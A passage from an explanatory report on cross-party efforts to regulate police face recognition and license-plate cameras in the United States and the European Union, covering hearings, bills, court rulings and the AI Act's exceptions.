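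Jordan said it was "time for a time-out," according to IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules*. Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican from North Carolina, told Cummings he had "hit the sweet spot that brings progressives and conservatives together" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Facial recognition moratorium receives bipartisan support in Congress*). Cummings said he expected to get legislation out.

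The members had different complaints. Jordan objected that states had let the FBI search their driver's license photos without any elected official's approval. At the second hearing, in June, a witness from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that such agreements had given the FBI access to 640 million photos. Jordan replied that there were "only 330 million people in the country" (IAPP, *At House hearing, lawmakers want answers on facial recognition from TSA, FBI*). The FBI had also not adequately addressed five of the GAO's recommendations (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight Committee Held Bipartisan Hearing on Federal Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition*, 2019). Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat who chaired the third hearing in January 2020, emphasized reliability, calling the technology "just not ready for prime time"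 (MeriTalk, *House hearing shows bipartisan support for facial recognition rules*).

The members never agreed on a text. If they had, their differing motives would not have been a problem. Cummings himself was unsure whether to seek a complete moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Bipartisan consensus in place for facial recognition regulation, lawmakers say*. A moratorium would have stopped police searches until Congress wrote rules, while regulation would have let them continue under conditions. Members who agreed on a "time-out" could still disagree about which one they wanted.

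The group also lost its leaders. Cummings died in October 2019. In the spring of 2020, Meadows became Trump's chief of staff and Jordan became the top Republican on the Judiciary Committee. Jordan's move might have helped, because that committee has the main responsibility for laws governing the FBI, but by then the pandemic and the coming election dominated the agenda. Lawmakers introduced a moratorium that June, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, but the sponsors were all Democrats. Republicans who distrusted the FBI did not necessarily want to restrict local police.

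Nor did any deadline force a decision, because the FBI's searches needed no renewal from Congress.

### The airport bill

A narrower proposal kept support from both parties. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses face recognition at airport checkpoints to compare each traveler's face with the photo on their identity document, which is much easier than searching millions of photos. Privacy advocates worry less about mistaken matches here than about travelers getting used to face scans they don't know they can refuse.

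The *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would limit the TSA's face scans and require the agency to let travelers prove their identity without one. Three Democratic senators (Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland) and three Republicans (John Kennedy of Louisiana, Roger Marshall of Kansas and Steve Daines of Montana) introduced the bill in May 2025. A 2023 version would have stopped the scans unless Congress specifically authorized them.

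The Senate Commerce Committee planned to vote on the bill on July 30, 2025, but removed it from the agenda that day. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said some members had questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airport Face-Scan Opt-Out Stalls After Travel Industry Pushback* (2025). The American Association of Airport Executives told its members in its *Airport Alert* (2025) that it had joined a broad coalition of aviation groups and technology companies in asking for a delay. The association said the bill would hold back improvements that airports needed to handle more passengers. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up as privacy bill derailed* describes resistance from federal agencies as well.

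Some privacy advocates also objected to the bill. By July the sponsors had prepared a substitute text that would have stopped the TSA from providing face recognition to airlines and airports, but would also have written an identity-check requirement for passengers into federal law. Papers, Please!, a group that defends the right to travel without showing identification, argued in *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025) that the harm from this requirement would outweigh the good in the rest of the bill. The senators had softened their proposal enough to lose allies but not enough to satisfy the airlines. The industry's opposition was probably decisive, since it had asked for the delay and got it.

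LegiScan's *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as still pending in committee. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Which laws had both parties behind them?

Cities and states moved faster than Congress, with very different political backing.

| Law | Backing | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Board of Supervisors, 8–1, in a heavily Democratic city | City agencies may not use face recognition |
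| Washington, 2020 | Democratic sponsor who worked for Microsoft; the company supported it | Agencies may use it after public reporting and testing; most live or continuous tracking needs a warrant |
| New Orleans, 2020 | City council in a heavily Democratic city | Ban on police use |
| Virginia, 2021 | Democratic sponsor, broad support from both parties | Local police need the legislature's permission |
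| Maine, 2021 | Democratic sponsor, unanimous in both chambers | Ban, with exceptions such as serious crimes |
| Utah, 2021 | Republican sponsor | Police may request searches for felonies, violent crimes and threats to life |
| Montana, 2023 | Republican sponsor | Most police searches need a warrant; no continuous face surveillance |

San Francisco was the first major American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. The ordinance also requires the Board of Supervisors to approve new surveillance equipment. Boston and Minneapolis later banned police use too. Civil-liberties and racial-justice groups won these bans in cities where Republicans had almost no say, so the bans are weak evidence about whether left and right can pass a law together.

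Maine provides better evidence of that. Its legislature included many Republicans, and none of them voted against a bill sponsored by Grayson Lookner, a progressive Democrat from Portland. The resulting law lets police request a face recognition search only if they have probable cause to believe the unidentified person in the image committed a serious crime. They must send the request to the FBI or to designated state offices. A match alone does not justify an arrest, and people can sue over violations.

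Ken Bogner, a Republican state senator, sponsored Montana's law two years before the state's ban on data purchases. It requires a warrant for face searches, the surveillance-reform coalition's usual remedy. But a warrant would not necessarily have helped Williams, because a judge would have seen video of a man stealing watches, which is good reason to search for that man. The police made their mistake afterward, when they accepted the wrong name. Detroit's lineup rule addresses bad matches like this one, while Montana's rule mainly protects people from searches without good cause.

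Washington's law divided people who said they wanted regulation. Its sponsor, Joe Nguyen, was a state senator and a Microsoft program manager. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the law as a model for other governments, while the ACLU of Washington opposed it and asked for a moratorium. Microsoft had an interest in rules that let agencies keep buying the technology, but such rules can still be useful because public reports and independent testing can expose a bad system. In June 2020, less than three months after the law passed, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until there was a national law. In 2021, King County, which includes Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, banned its own agencies from using the technology.

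### The bans that did not last

Virginia's 2021 law let police use face recognition once the legislature approved it, and they asked for approval the following year. Scott Surovell, a Democratic state senator, sponsored the bill, and Glenn Youngkin, the Republican governor, signed it. It permits searches for 14 purposes and forbids live tracking. The software must score at least 98 percent in NIST testing, with little variation between demographic groups. This requirement excludes less accurate software, but it can't prevent an error like Detroit's, because software that passes a test on clear photos can still make a mistake when an officer submits a blurry one.

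New Orleans reversed its ban in July 2022, when violent crime was rising and the mayor and police wanted the tool back. The council voted 4 to 2 to allow searches in violent-crime cases, with a supervisor's approval and regular reports. In both places, Democrats helped undo a restriction that Democrats had sponsored. Support for giving police another way to solve crimes also crosses party lines, and it grows when crime rises.

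### What changed in practice

The New Orleans reports contain some of the few public figures on the results of face recognition searches. Between October 2022 and August 2023, the police obtained 15 searches. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. That is too few searches to give a reliable error rate, but the change seems to have helped the city solve few crimes in its first year. Reporting rules are useful because the council could not have known this without them.

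The reports did not cover a camera network run by Project NOLA, a private nonprofit. The network used live face recognition to look for wanted people and sent alerts to officers' phones. The city's rules allowed searches of still images in particular investigations, but not continuous scanning of the public. The police superintendent suspended the alerts in April 2025, after about two years, while the department reviewed whether they were legal.

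Officers elsewhere got around bans by asking another agency to run the search. Press investigations in 2024 found that San Francisco police had made at least five such requests since 2019, none of which produced a match. They also found that a neighboring department had given police in Austin, Texas, the results of at least 13 searches despite that city's ban. Many agencies can run such searches. EFF obtained records showing that about 580 local, state and federal agencies and their subdivisions could search Michigan's shared photo database from their desks. A state law can prevent these workarounds more easily than a city ban can, because it also covers neighboring departments and often the database itself.

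Detroit's settlement also required an audit of every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face search led to an arrest or a warrant. If no independent evidence supported the arrest, the police had to notify the prosecutor. But the department's own civil rights division carried out the audit, which made it weaker than an outside one.

### Face scans by immigration agents

In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the picture with photos in federal databases, including those that border officers have taken of travelers. It can return a name, a date of birth and immigration records. According to a Department of Homeland Security document, people may not refuse the scan, and the government can keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens.

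Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated a match as "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted it. Detroit's directive, by contrast, tells officers that a match is never a positive identification. It also forbids them to use face recognition on mobile devices or for checking anyone's immigration status.

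Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that federal agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. If only one scan in a thousand returned the wrong person, agents could mistakenly question or detain about 100 people. The true error rate may differ, because agents photograph people outdoors, in bad light and sometimes against their will.

States have limited power to stop federal agents from using face recognition, because the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating how federal officers do their work. They can still withhold driver's license photos and forbid their own police to run searches for immigration agents. In 2017, Vermont ended its license-photo-sharing arrangement with the FBI after concluding that it violated state law, according to IAPP's report on the first Oversight hearing. But withholding license photos does little against an app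 that can search the federal government's own travel and visa photos.

Only Congress or the federal courts can directly limit federal agencies' use of face recognition. In February 2026, Markey, Merkley and other Democrats introduced a bill to bar the immigration agencies from using it. None of the three Republicans who had sponsored the airport bill with them had joined when the new bill was introduced. The airport bill would protect anyone who flies, including Republican voters, while the new one would restrict immigration enforcement, a priority of the Republican president. The three might find it easier to support a bill covering every federal agency, but that would give the FBI and the travel industry a reason to oppose it.

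## What has the backlash against license-plate cameras achieved?

Opponents of automated license plate readers (ALPRs) have won more from local governments than from courts or Congress. Communities canceled 165 contracts with Flock Safety, the largest supplier, in about the first eight months of 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Flock says it is gaining customers much faster than it is losing them. Most of the judges whose rulings drew attention in 2026 sided with the police. In the fall of 2026, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills against the cameras, but none appears to have passed either chamber by early December.

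### From one camera to a national search

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car. Software reads the plate number, identifies the make, model and other features, and stores these details with the time and place. As Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) explains, police can later search for a plate number, a description, or every car that drove through an area at a given time.

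The description search depends most on AI. An officer who knows only that a thief left in a dark pickup with a roof rack can search for all such trucks near the shop that evening. This can produce a lead when nobody saw the plate, but it can also make people suspects because they happen to own a similar truck.

A town's cameras become part of a national system when its police share their data. Flock claims more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and more than 6,000 agencies in its sharing network, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). A department with a handful of cameras can search records from tens of thousands of others, and thousands of departments can often search its records too. The network may be larger than that. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Joshua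 Michael, a cybersecurity researcher, counted more than 170,000 cameras in use. Michael says he got location data with an access token that Flock had left exposed on its website.

A deputy in Texas looking for a car can enter its plate number and a reason, and the system will search the cameras of every agency that shares its data nationally. Those agencies don't have to approve the search, and they may learn of it only if someone reads the log. The stated reason is a weak check. Reason magazine describes an Oklahoma case in which a deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" when all he knew about a passing car was that it had a California plate.

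Federal agents have gained access to local data too. Flock let federal authorities search local plate records in a pilot program, according to News From The States. In Louisville, Colorado, data reached out-of-state police and federal immigration agents, which violated police policy, according to *Colorado lawmaker considers regulation to prevent abuses and misuses* (2025), a post on the campaign site Ban the Cams. A city council may therefore buy cameras to catch car thieves without deciding whether immigration agents should use the data.

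### The searches that caused the anger

According to a Vox summary quoted in Reason, critics on the right usually attack the cameras as government overreach, while critics on the left connect them with corporate surveillance, racist policing, and abortion and immigration enforcement. The best-known incidents fit this summary fairly well.

In May 2025, sheriff's officers in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his officers wanted to get her to a hospital. EFF later published records showing that the officers had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors about charging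 her. Illinois law already restricted the use of plate data in abortion investigations, but the search still included Illinois cameras.

Concern about immigration enforcement drove many of the early local campaigns. Michigan Public reported in February 2026 that residents of various cities feared their local data was contributing to a federal "deportation dragnet."

Other incidents could anger people of any politics. Reason cites reports of a police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, who tracked an ex-girlfriend 164 times, and of Wisconsin officers who ran more than 100 searches on a Navy veteran after he lawfully recorded a traffic stop. In September 2026, five Indianapolis police officers faced arrest for allegedly using Flock to track personal contacts, some with hundreds of searches. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida driver, spent 13 days in jail, including more than three in solitary confinement, because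 her car was the same model as one linked to a crime a few miles away.

### How many crimes do the cameras solve?

More than 180 police agencies in Michigan use the cameras to find stolen cars and follow vehicles during criminal investigations, according to Michigan Public's *Bipartisan push grows for stricter rules on license plate reader cameras* (2026). In a statement to Axios for *Senate Republican investigates Flock cameras* (2026), Flock also emphasized finding missing people. Some of these benefits are plausible, since a camera that reads a stolen car's plate can show officers where to look if the plate is on a watchlist. Stieber's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) reports that even Tempe, Arizona, credited the cameras with helping its police when it announced that it was ending its contract.

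Flock's broader claims have less support. In 2024 it published a study by its employees estimating that its technology helps solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. An academic who had helped oversee the study later told the news site 404 Media that he had concerns about the data. *Procurement Power* (Hamid, 2025), written for EFF, which opposes the cameras, reports that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras work and received none.

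Even when a police report mentions a camera, police might have solved the case without it. To measure the cameras' effect, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without them, preferably where chance decided which places got them first. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because cities often buy cameras when crime is high, and crime may then fall for other reasons.

The cameras very probably help police solve some crimes, but it is much less clear that police need to keep weeks of records of everyone's movements to do so. Police can receive an alert about a stolen car without storing records of any other car. Stored records help most when someone reports a crime late, for example when homeowners discover a burglary after a week's vacation.

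Flock has added controls in response to the criticism. It paused its federal pilots in August 2025 and announced more safeguards in mid-2026, when it called abuse of its technology "unacceptable" at any level. A critic quoted by Common Dreams thought the company was still focused more on "a PR problem" than on the harm. Flock also offers tools for auditing searches. The number of officers fired or arrested for misuse has kept growing, which could reflect more misuse or better audits catching more offenders.

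### Why cities could act first

Austin, Texas, let its Flock pilot expire on July 1, 2025. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon, also ended their contracts, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that the city council of Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to leave Flock after discovering unauthorized access to its data.

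These are mostly liberal cities, but the places that left later were more politically varied. A list kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, includes four from October 2026: Kewaskum, Wisconsin; El Lago, Texas; Arvada, Colorado; and heavily Republican Maries County, Missouri. Kewaskum's police chief cited pushback throughout the county. Arvada's chief said the department's job also included "maintaining public trust."

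Camera contracts usually expire, so the surveillance ends if the council does nothing. This gives local opponents the same advantage that sunset clauses gave the coalition in Congress. Austin, Kewaskum and El Lago all declined to renew their contracts. Some police chiefs can also make that decision without a vote. But a later chief or council can sign a new contract just as easily, unless the city also passes a ban, as El Lago has begun to do.

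The losses are still small compared with Flock's business. The 165 cancellations equal about 3 percent of the 5,000 communities that the company says use its products. Flock says new city partnerships have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. If every cancellation counts as a nonrenewal, that would mean about 1,650 new partnerships in eight months, a third of its customer base. The company has not disclosed the number of new partnerships, and its count of nonrenewals may leave out contracts that cities ended early.

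Canceling a contract does not always end the surveillance. Smalley reports that some police departments left Flock and signed with another plate-reader company. Residents of a city that cancels can also still be recorded when they drive through a town that hasn't, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, which Lee describes as keeping its cameras.

### When does a series of snapshots become a search?

The cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, photographed Lee Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months and Crystal Arrington's 325 times. The Institute for Justice sued the city on their behalf, arguing that police needed a warrant. In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for Norfolk because the plaintiffs had not shown that its 176 cameras could track "the whole of a person's movements," as Courthouse News reports.

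The regional appeals court had earlier ruled against Baltimore's use of planes to watch the whole city continuously. Davis thought Norfolk's cameras fell far short of that, according to The Record. But he wrote that the answer in Norfolk was "not today" (quoted by WHRO (2026)), and he left open a different result if the network grows.

The plaintiffs filed their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) in April, and the appeal appears to still be pending. The ACLU and EFF filed a brief supporting the appeal, according to Stop Flock's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* (2026), and the campaign site Ban Flock Cameras lists the Cato Institute as another supporter. Groups on the left and right are on the same side in this case, as they were in *Chatrie* at the Supreme Court.

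Other trial courts have since disagreed about the same question:

| Court, 2026 | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Federal court, Central California, September | Searching Flock's database is not a Fourth Amendment search |
| Federal court, Oklahoma, October | The search violated the Fourth Amendment; evidence suppressed |
| California state court, reported in October | Dismissed a challenge to San Jose's nearly 500 cameras |
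| Federal court, Alabama, November | No violation; evidence allowed |

In the Oklahoma case, the deputy's query returned more than 50 sightings in several states over a month. Judge Sara Hill reasoned that people may expect a friend to mention seeing their car last week, but don't expect a stranger to hand them a log of their travels for the past 30 days. In Alabama, Judge Bill Lewis found this reasoning unpersuasive. Lewis wrote that each record is only "a snapshot" of a car on a public road, where drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements, and that a court may not speculate about what Flock might be able to do later.

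EFF and the ACLU of Northern California plan to appeal the San Jose decision. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026) object that the judge ignored Supreme Court rulings on how invasive location data becomes when the government accumulates it. *Chatrie*, decided five months after the Norfolk ruling, partly supports their objection because it covers even short periods of tracking. But the phone data in that case was nearly continuous, while Norfolk's cameras recorded Schmidt's car three or four times a day, always on a public street.

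The police therefore have the stronger case when an officer checks where a car was on one evening, but their case is much weaker when a single query returns a month of travel across several states. A test that depends on how much the cameras capture is also hard to apply, because no city can tell which additional camera would make its network unconstitutional. Legislatures can draw a clearer line by limiting how long police keep the data.

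### How long states let police keep the data

New Hampshire requires police to delete plate data within three minutes, while Alabama allows five years, according to HeraldNet. Schmidt's case gives a rough idea of what these limits mean. If cameras kept photographing his car at the same rate, police would have about this many records of it at any time:

| Retention period | Records of one car |
|---|---|
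| 3 minutes (New Hampshire) | Almost always none |
| 72 hours (proposed in Washington State) | 10 |
| 14 days (proposed in Michigan) | 50 |
| 30 days (common for Flock customers) | 100 |
| 5 years (Alabama) | 6,300 |

Short retention limits protect everyone without requiring anyone to judge whether a particular search was proper. But they don't control who searches the data that remains, so state bills usually add other rules. The Washington proposal would have restricted searches to purposes such as investigating felonies and finding stolen cars or missing people. A California bill would have barred contracts that give federal and out-of-state police access by default, which would address searches like the one the Texas officers ran.

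Michigan's bill, from Republican state senator Jim Runestad, has support from both parties and would require a warrant for some searches. But it exempts active criminal investigations and missing-person cases, which account for most of the uses police cite for the cameras. The warrant rule would mainly stop searches that officers have little reason to run.

Virginia enacted a 21-day limit on keeping license-plate data in 2025. In September 2026, Texas and Florida also significantly restricted the use of Flock, according to The Record. Republicans govern both states, so resistance had spread beyond places where Democrats objected to immigration enforcement.

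### Public opinion

In a national YouGov survey in late August 2026, 46 percent of respondents said they would oppose plate readers "for law enforcement purposes" in their communities, 38 percent were in favor and 17 percent were unsure. A year earlier, YouGov had found 45 percent in support and 33 percent opposed. The question did not mention stalking, deportations or recovered cars, any of which might have changed the answers.

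Opposition rose by 13 points overall but by only four among Republicans, from 29 to 33 percent, according to Reason. Most of the change must have come from Democrats and independents. Republican politicians who want to restrict the cameras do not have majority support among their own voters, most of whom either support the cameras or have no firm opinion.

### The federal turn

The House voted in April 2024 to ban government data purchases but made an exception for license plate readers. In May 2026, Representatives Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chuy García, an Illinois Democrat, proposed an amendment to the highway bill that would have banned the readers for every purpose except tolls. More than 40 civil-society groups supported it, according to EPIC (2026), which also warned that the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on nationwide plate reading. The amendment does not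 appear to have become law.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who has usually been friendly to the police, opened an investigation into Flock on August 26. As chair of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, he sent the company's chief executive a letter demanding documents. *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026) reproduces the letter. A week later he extended the investigation to Motorola Solutions, Verkada and Axon. This mattered because a law aimed only at Flock would have let police departments switch to a competitor.

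At the subcommittee's hearing on September 23, Isaacs testified, often in tears, about her time in jail. Hawley said the networks were unique less because of the number of cameras than because they were linked and "searchable by AI." Members of both parties expressed alarm, much as they had at the 2019 face-recognition hearings, but this time several members had written bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main rule | What local police could still do |
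|---|---|---|---|
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act, July | Tim Burchett (R) | Federal agencies may not buy or use plate readers; no federal money for local ones | Use cameras they pay for themselves |
| Flock-Off Act, September | Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison (R) | No federal money for plate readers or networked cameras that scan faces | Use cameras they pay for themselves |
| Stop Flock Abuse Act, September | Hawley (R) | Limits on searches, storage and sharing | Search recent data with written approval |
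| Ban Flock Act, October | Bernie Sanders (I), Jeff Merkley (D), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | No federal use; no federal funding for states that use plate readers | Use cameras only if their state gives up federal funding |

The Flock-Off Act has the broadest group of backers. Its cosponsors include Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat from California, and four Republicans, among them Lauren Boebert and Chip Roy. Massie's *Flock-Off Act* (2026) would give federal agencies 180 days to remove cameras bought with federal money and would require local governments that broke the rule to repay the funds. The bill makes exceptions for toll collection and for border-security cameras within a mile of the Mexican or Canadian border. It does not require warrants or limit how long police may keep data.

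Hawley's bill has almost the opposite rules. It would leave the cameras in place but require deletion of the data after ten days, written approval before a search and regular audits by supervisors. Companies and local governments could not sell or share the data with private parties, and plate cameras could not use face recognition. The bill would also exempt driver data from public-records requests. That would keep neighbors from looking up a driver's movements, but if the exemption also covered search logs, reporters would find it harder to uncover the kind of abuse that prompted the bill.

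Two more Republican bills rely on warrants, the coalition's usual approach. A bill from Greg Steube of Florida would generally require federal agencies to get a warrant before searching networked plate readers, with exceptions for emergencies and missing people. Keith Self of Texas has proposed a similar rule for state and local data, according to his office.

### Do left and right want the same rule?

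Burchett, Massie, Khanna and Sanders share more than a dislike of one company. They all support bills that would stop the federal government from paying for the cameras, and Steube called the issue "probably one of the very few things" on which he and Sanders agree.

Massie disagrees with Sanders, Merkley and Ocasio-Cortez about local police. He thinks federal taxpayers should not have to "fund the surveillance state," but that a town that wants cameras can buy its own. The other three would use federal funding to pressure states to give up the cameras. Conservatives who think the federal government is too big have good reason to reject that method, even if they dislike the cameras. Massie's border exception, though narrow, could put off Democrats who joined the campaign because of immigration enforcement.

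The bills also address different harms. The approvals and audits in Hawley's bill could stop an officer from using the cameras to stalk an ex-girlfriend, but the Flock-Off Act would not in a town that pays for its own cameras. A ban on federal access would help immigrants, unless local officers ran searches for federal agents. None of the rules about storage or approval would clearly have helped Isaacs. The police suspected her because her car resembled another, so she needed a rule like Detroit's, which requires independent evidence before officers act on a software match.

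Some of the cameras' opponents may also dislike the side effects of the backlash. In *Could Congress's Anti-Flock Surveillance Bill Ban Automated Traffic Enforcement, Too?*, Fitzgerald (2026) asks whether the Flock-Off Act could ban speed and red-light cameras, which many street-safety advocates want to keep. The bill's definition seems to include cameras that read plates automatically and send the records to a remote system, and its only traffic exception is for tolls.

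Chad Marlow of the ACLU called it "a very good sign" that leaders of both parties were sponsoring bills, but said that Congress had to unite around one and that only a ban would fully protect people. Both sides already support cutting off federal money and access, so a bill that did this would be the easiest to unite around. But it would leave thousands of locally funded cameras running, with no new limit on how local police search the data.

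On November 10, Focal News counted at least nine proposals pending or expected. Neither chamber appears to have voted on any of the bills by early December, and Smalley was unsure whether congressional leaders would make time for them before the session ends. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that don't pass by early January 2027. Hawley will also lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate.

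## How have cross-party alliances fared in Europe?

Cross-party alliances have won votes in the European Parliament against live face recognition and the mass scanning of private messages, but then lost part of those gains in negotiations with national governments. In Britain, politicians from several parties called in 2023 for a halt to live face recognition, but police have used it far more since.

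The European Commission proposes European Union laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must then agree on a text, usually in closed talks called trilogues. Members of the Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups by political outlook rather than by country. The largest group, the center-right European People's Party (EPP), has about a quarter of the seats, so every majority needs several groups.

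### The Parliament's ban on live face recognition

In October 2021 the Parliament voted 377 to 248 to call for a ban on police face recognition, at least for mass surveillance in public places, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021). Rogal's *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (2021) reported that the center-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew Europe and the Greens voted for it without exception, while all but seven EPP members who voted opposed it. The resolution had no legal force, but it showed that the EPP could lose on this issue.

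The Commission had already proposed a binding law, the AI Act. The draft banned live face recognition by police in public places but made exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objected in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) that police could have put cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants.

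In the spring of 2023, negotiators from all seven parliamentary groups agreed to remove the exceptions. In return for the EPP's agreement, police could still search recorded footage with a court's approval. But just before the full Parliament voted in June, the EPP tried to restore exceptions for live use. Geoffroy Didier, a French member of the group, accused the other parties of putting ideology above safety, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, replied that people who wanted to hide from the cameras would succeed "and innocent people will pay the price."

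The EPP lost the vote on banning live facial recognition in public spaces by 335 to 235, according to *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). EDRi reported smaller margins, from 38 to 94 votes, in the separate votes on biometric rules. Parliament then approved its full version of the AI Act by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, and most of the EPP voted in favor.

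S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left led the opposition to the EPP's exceptions. The alliance was broad, but it ran from the left to the liberal center and did not depend on the right.

### What Article 5 allows

The governments wanted wider exceptions than the Commission had proposed. Germany and Austria openly disagreed, according to EDRi, but several other governments refused to accept a ban. After three days of talks in December 2023, negotiators restored exceptions for live use. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the bans took effect in February 2025.

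Article 5 of the act forbids police to use live face recognition in public places except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They may also use it to look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape and armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

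A judge or an independent administrative body must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

| | Parliament's version, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public | Banned | Banned with three exceptions |
| Searches of recorded footage | Police only, for serious crimes, with a court's approval | Allowed; a judge or administrative body must usually approve within 48 hours |
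| Software that infers emotions | Banned for police, border agencies, employers and schools | Banned for employers and schools |
| Software that predicts who will commit crimes | Banned | Banned if it relies only on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras indiscriminately to build a database | Banned | Banned |

The rule on recorded footage also has a large exception. Police don't need approval to identify a suspect for the first time if verifiable facts connect the person in the image with a crime. The search that led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams would probably qualify, because a video showed the thief taking the watches.

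Still, the Parliament's vote had some effect on the final law. The Commission's draft would have allowed police to look for suspects in 32 kinds of crime, twice as many as the final text. The exceptions also take effect only in countries that pass their own laws permitting live face recognition, and those laws can be stricter than the EU's. Opponents therefore get another chance in each national parliament, where they only have to prevent a new law from passing.

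The EU's AI Act does not cover national security, and its limits on police use are open to dispute. In March 2025, Hungary let police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Pride marches. Attending a banned event is a minor offense and is not among the 16 crimes for which the act lets police identify suspects with live face recognition. But the act's strict rules apply only to live identification, so the legality of Hungary's law depended partly on how quickly police ran face recognition on the pictures.

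In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover searches of recorded footage, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It did not propose changing the rules on live face recognition.

### How a minority of governments blocked a duty to scan

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would let authorities order companies to search their users' private messages. Critics call it "Chat Control." The proposal covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company could search these only on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption.

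In 2023 the Parliament decided that orders should be issued only as a last resort, and that a judicial authority should have to approve each one. The fight in the Council took longer. The Council approves most laws by a qualified majority of at least 15 governments that represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more governments can therefore block a law if they represent more than 35 percent of the population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so undecided governments that abstain help the opponents.

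Poland, the Netherlands and Austria were among the governments that had objected to mandatory scanning of messages, but without Germany the objectors represented too few people to form a blocking minority. Germany has nearly 19 percent of the EU's population, more than half of what a blocking minority needs. In October 2025, it ruled out scanning the messages of people who were not under suspicion. Denmark, which was chairing the Council, canceled a planned vote, and in November the governments agreed on a version without the duty to scan. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, notes that both the Parliament and the governments had by then rejected scanning encrypted messages on people's devices.

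This alliance was more successful than the one on face recognition, because the opponents had a majority in the Parliament and enough governments in the Council. But the Council also wanted to let companies keep scanning voluntarily, and fewer governments opposed that.

### The return of voluntary scanning

EU privacy law generally forbids companies to scan private messages. Under a temporary exemption, companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft scanned messages for child abuse material. The exemption was due to expire on April 3, 2026. On March 11, the Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission wanted, but talks with the governments failed. The Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), and the exemption lapsed.

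The EPP Group said that as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse were going missing every day, and that companies' voluntary searches had led to four out of five criminal investigations. These are a party's figures, and a report is not a confirmed crime. But if the second figure is even roughly right, the police would lose much of their evidence under a ban on scanning.

The strength of the case for scanning depends partly on what companies look for. Software can find known abuse images by comparing files with a database of confirmed ones, but it has to interpret pictures or conversations to find new images or adults grooming children. If it wrongly flagged one photo in 10,000, a service carrying 100 million photos a day would flag about 10,000 innocent ones daily.

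In July the governments sent the extension back to the Parliament. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* shows how each group voted on July 7 on whether to fast-track it:

| Group | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0 | 29 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0 | 49 |
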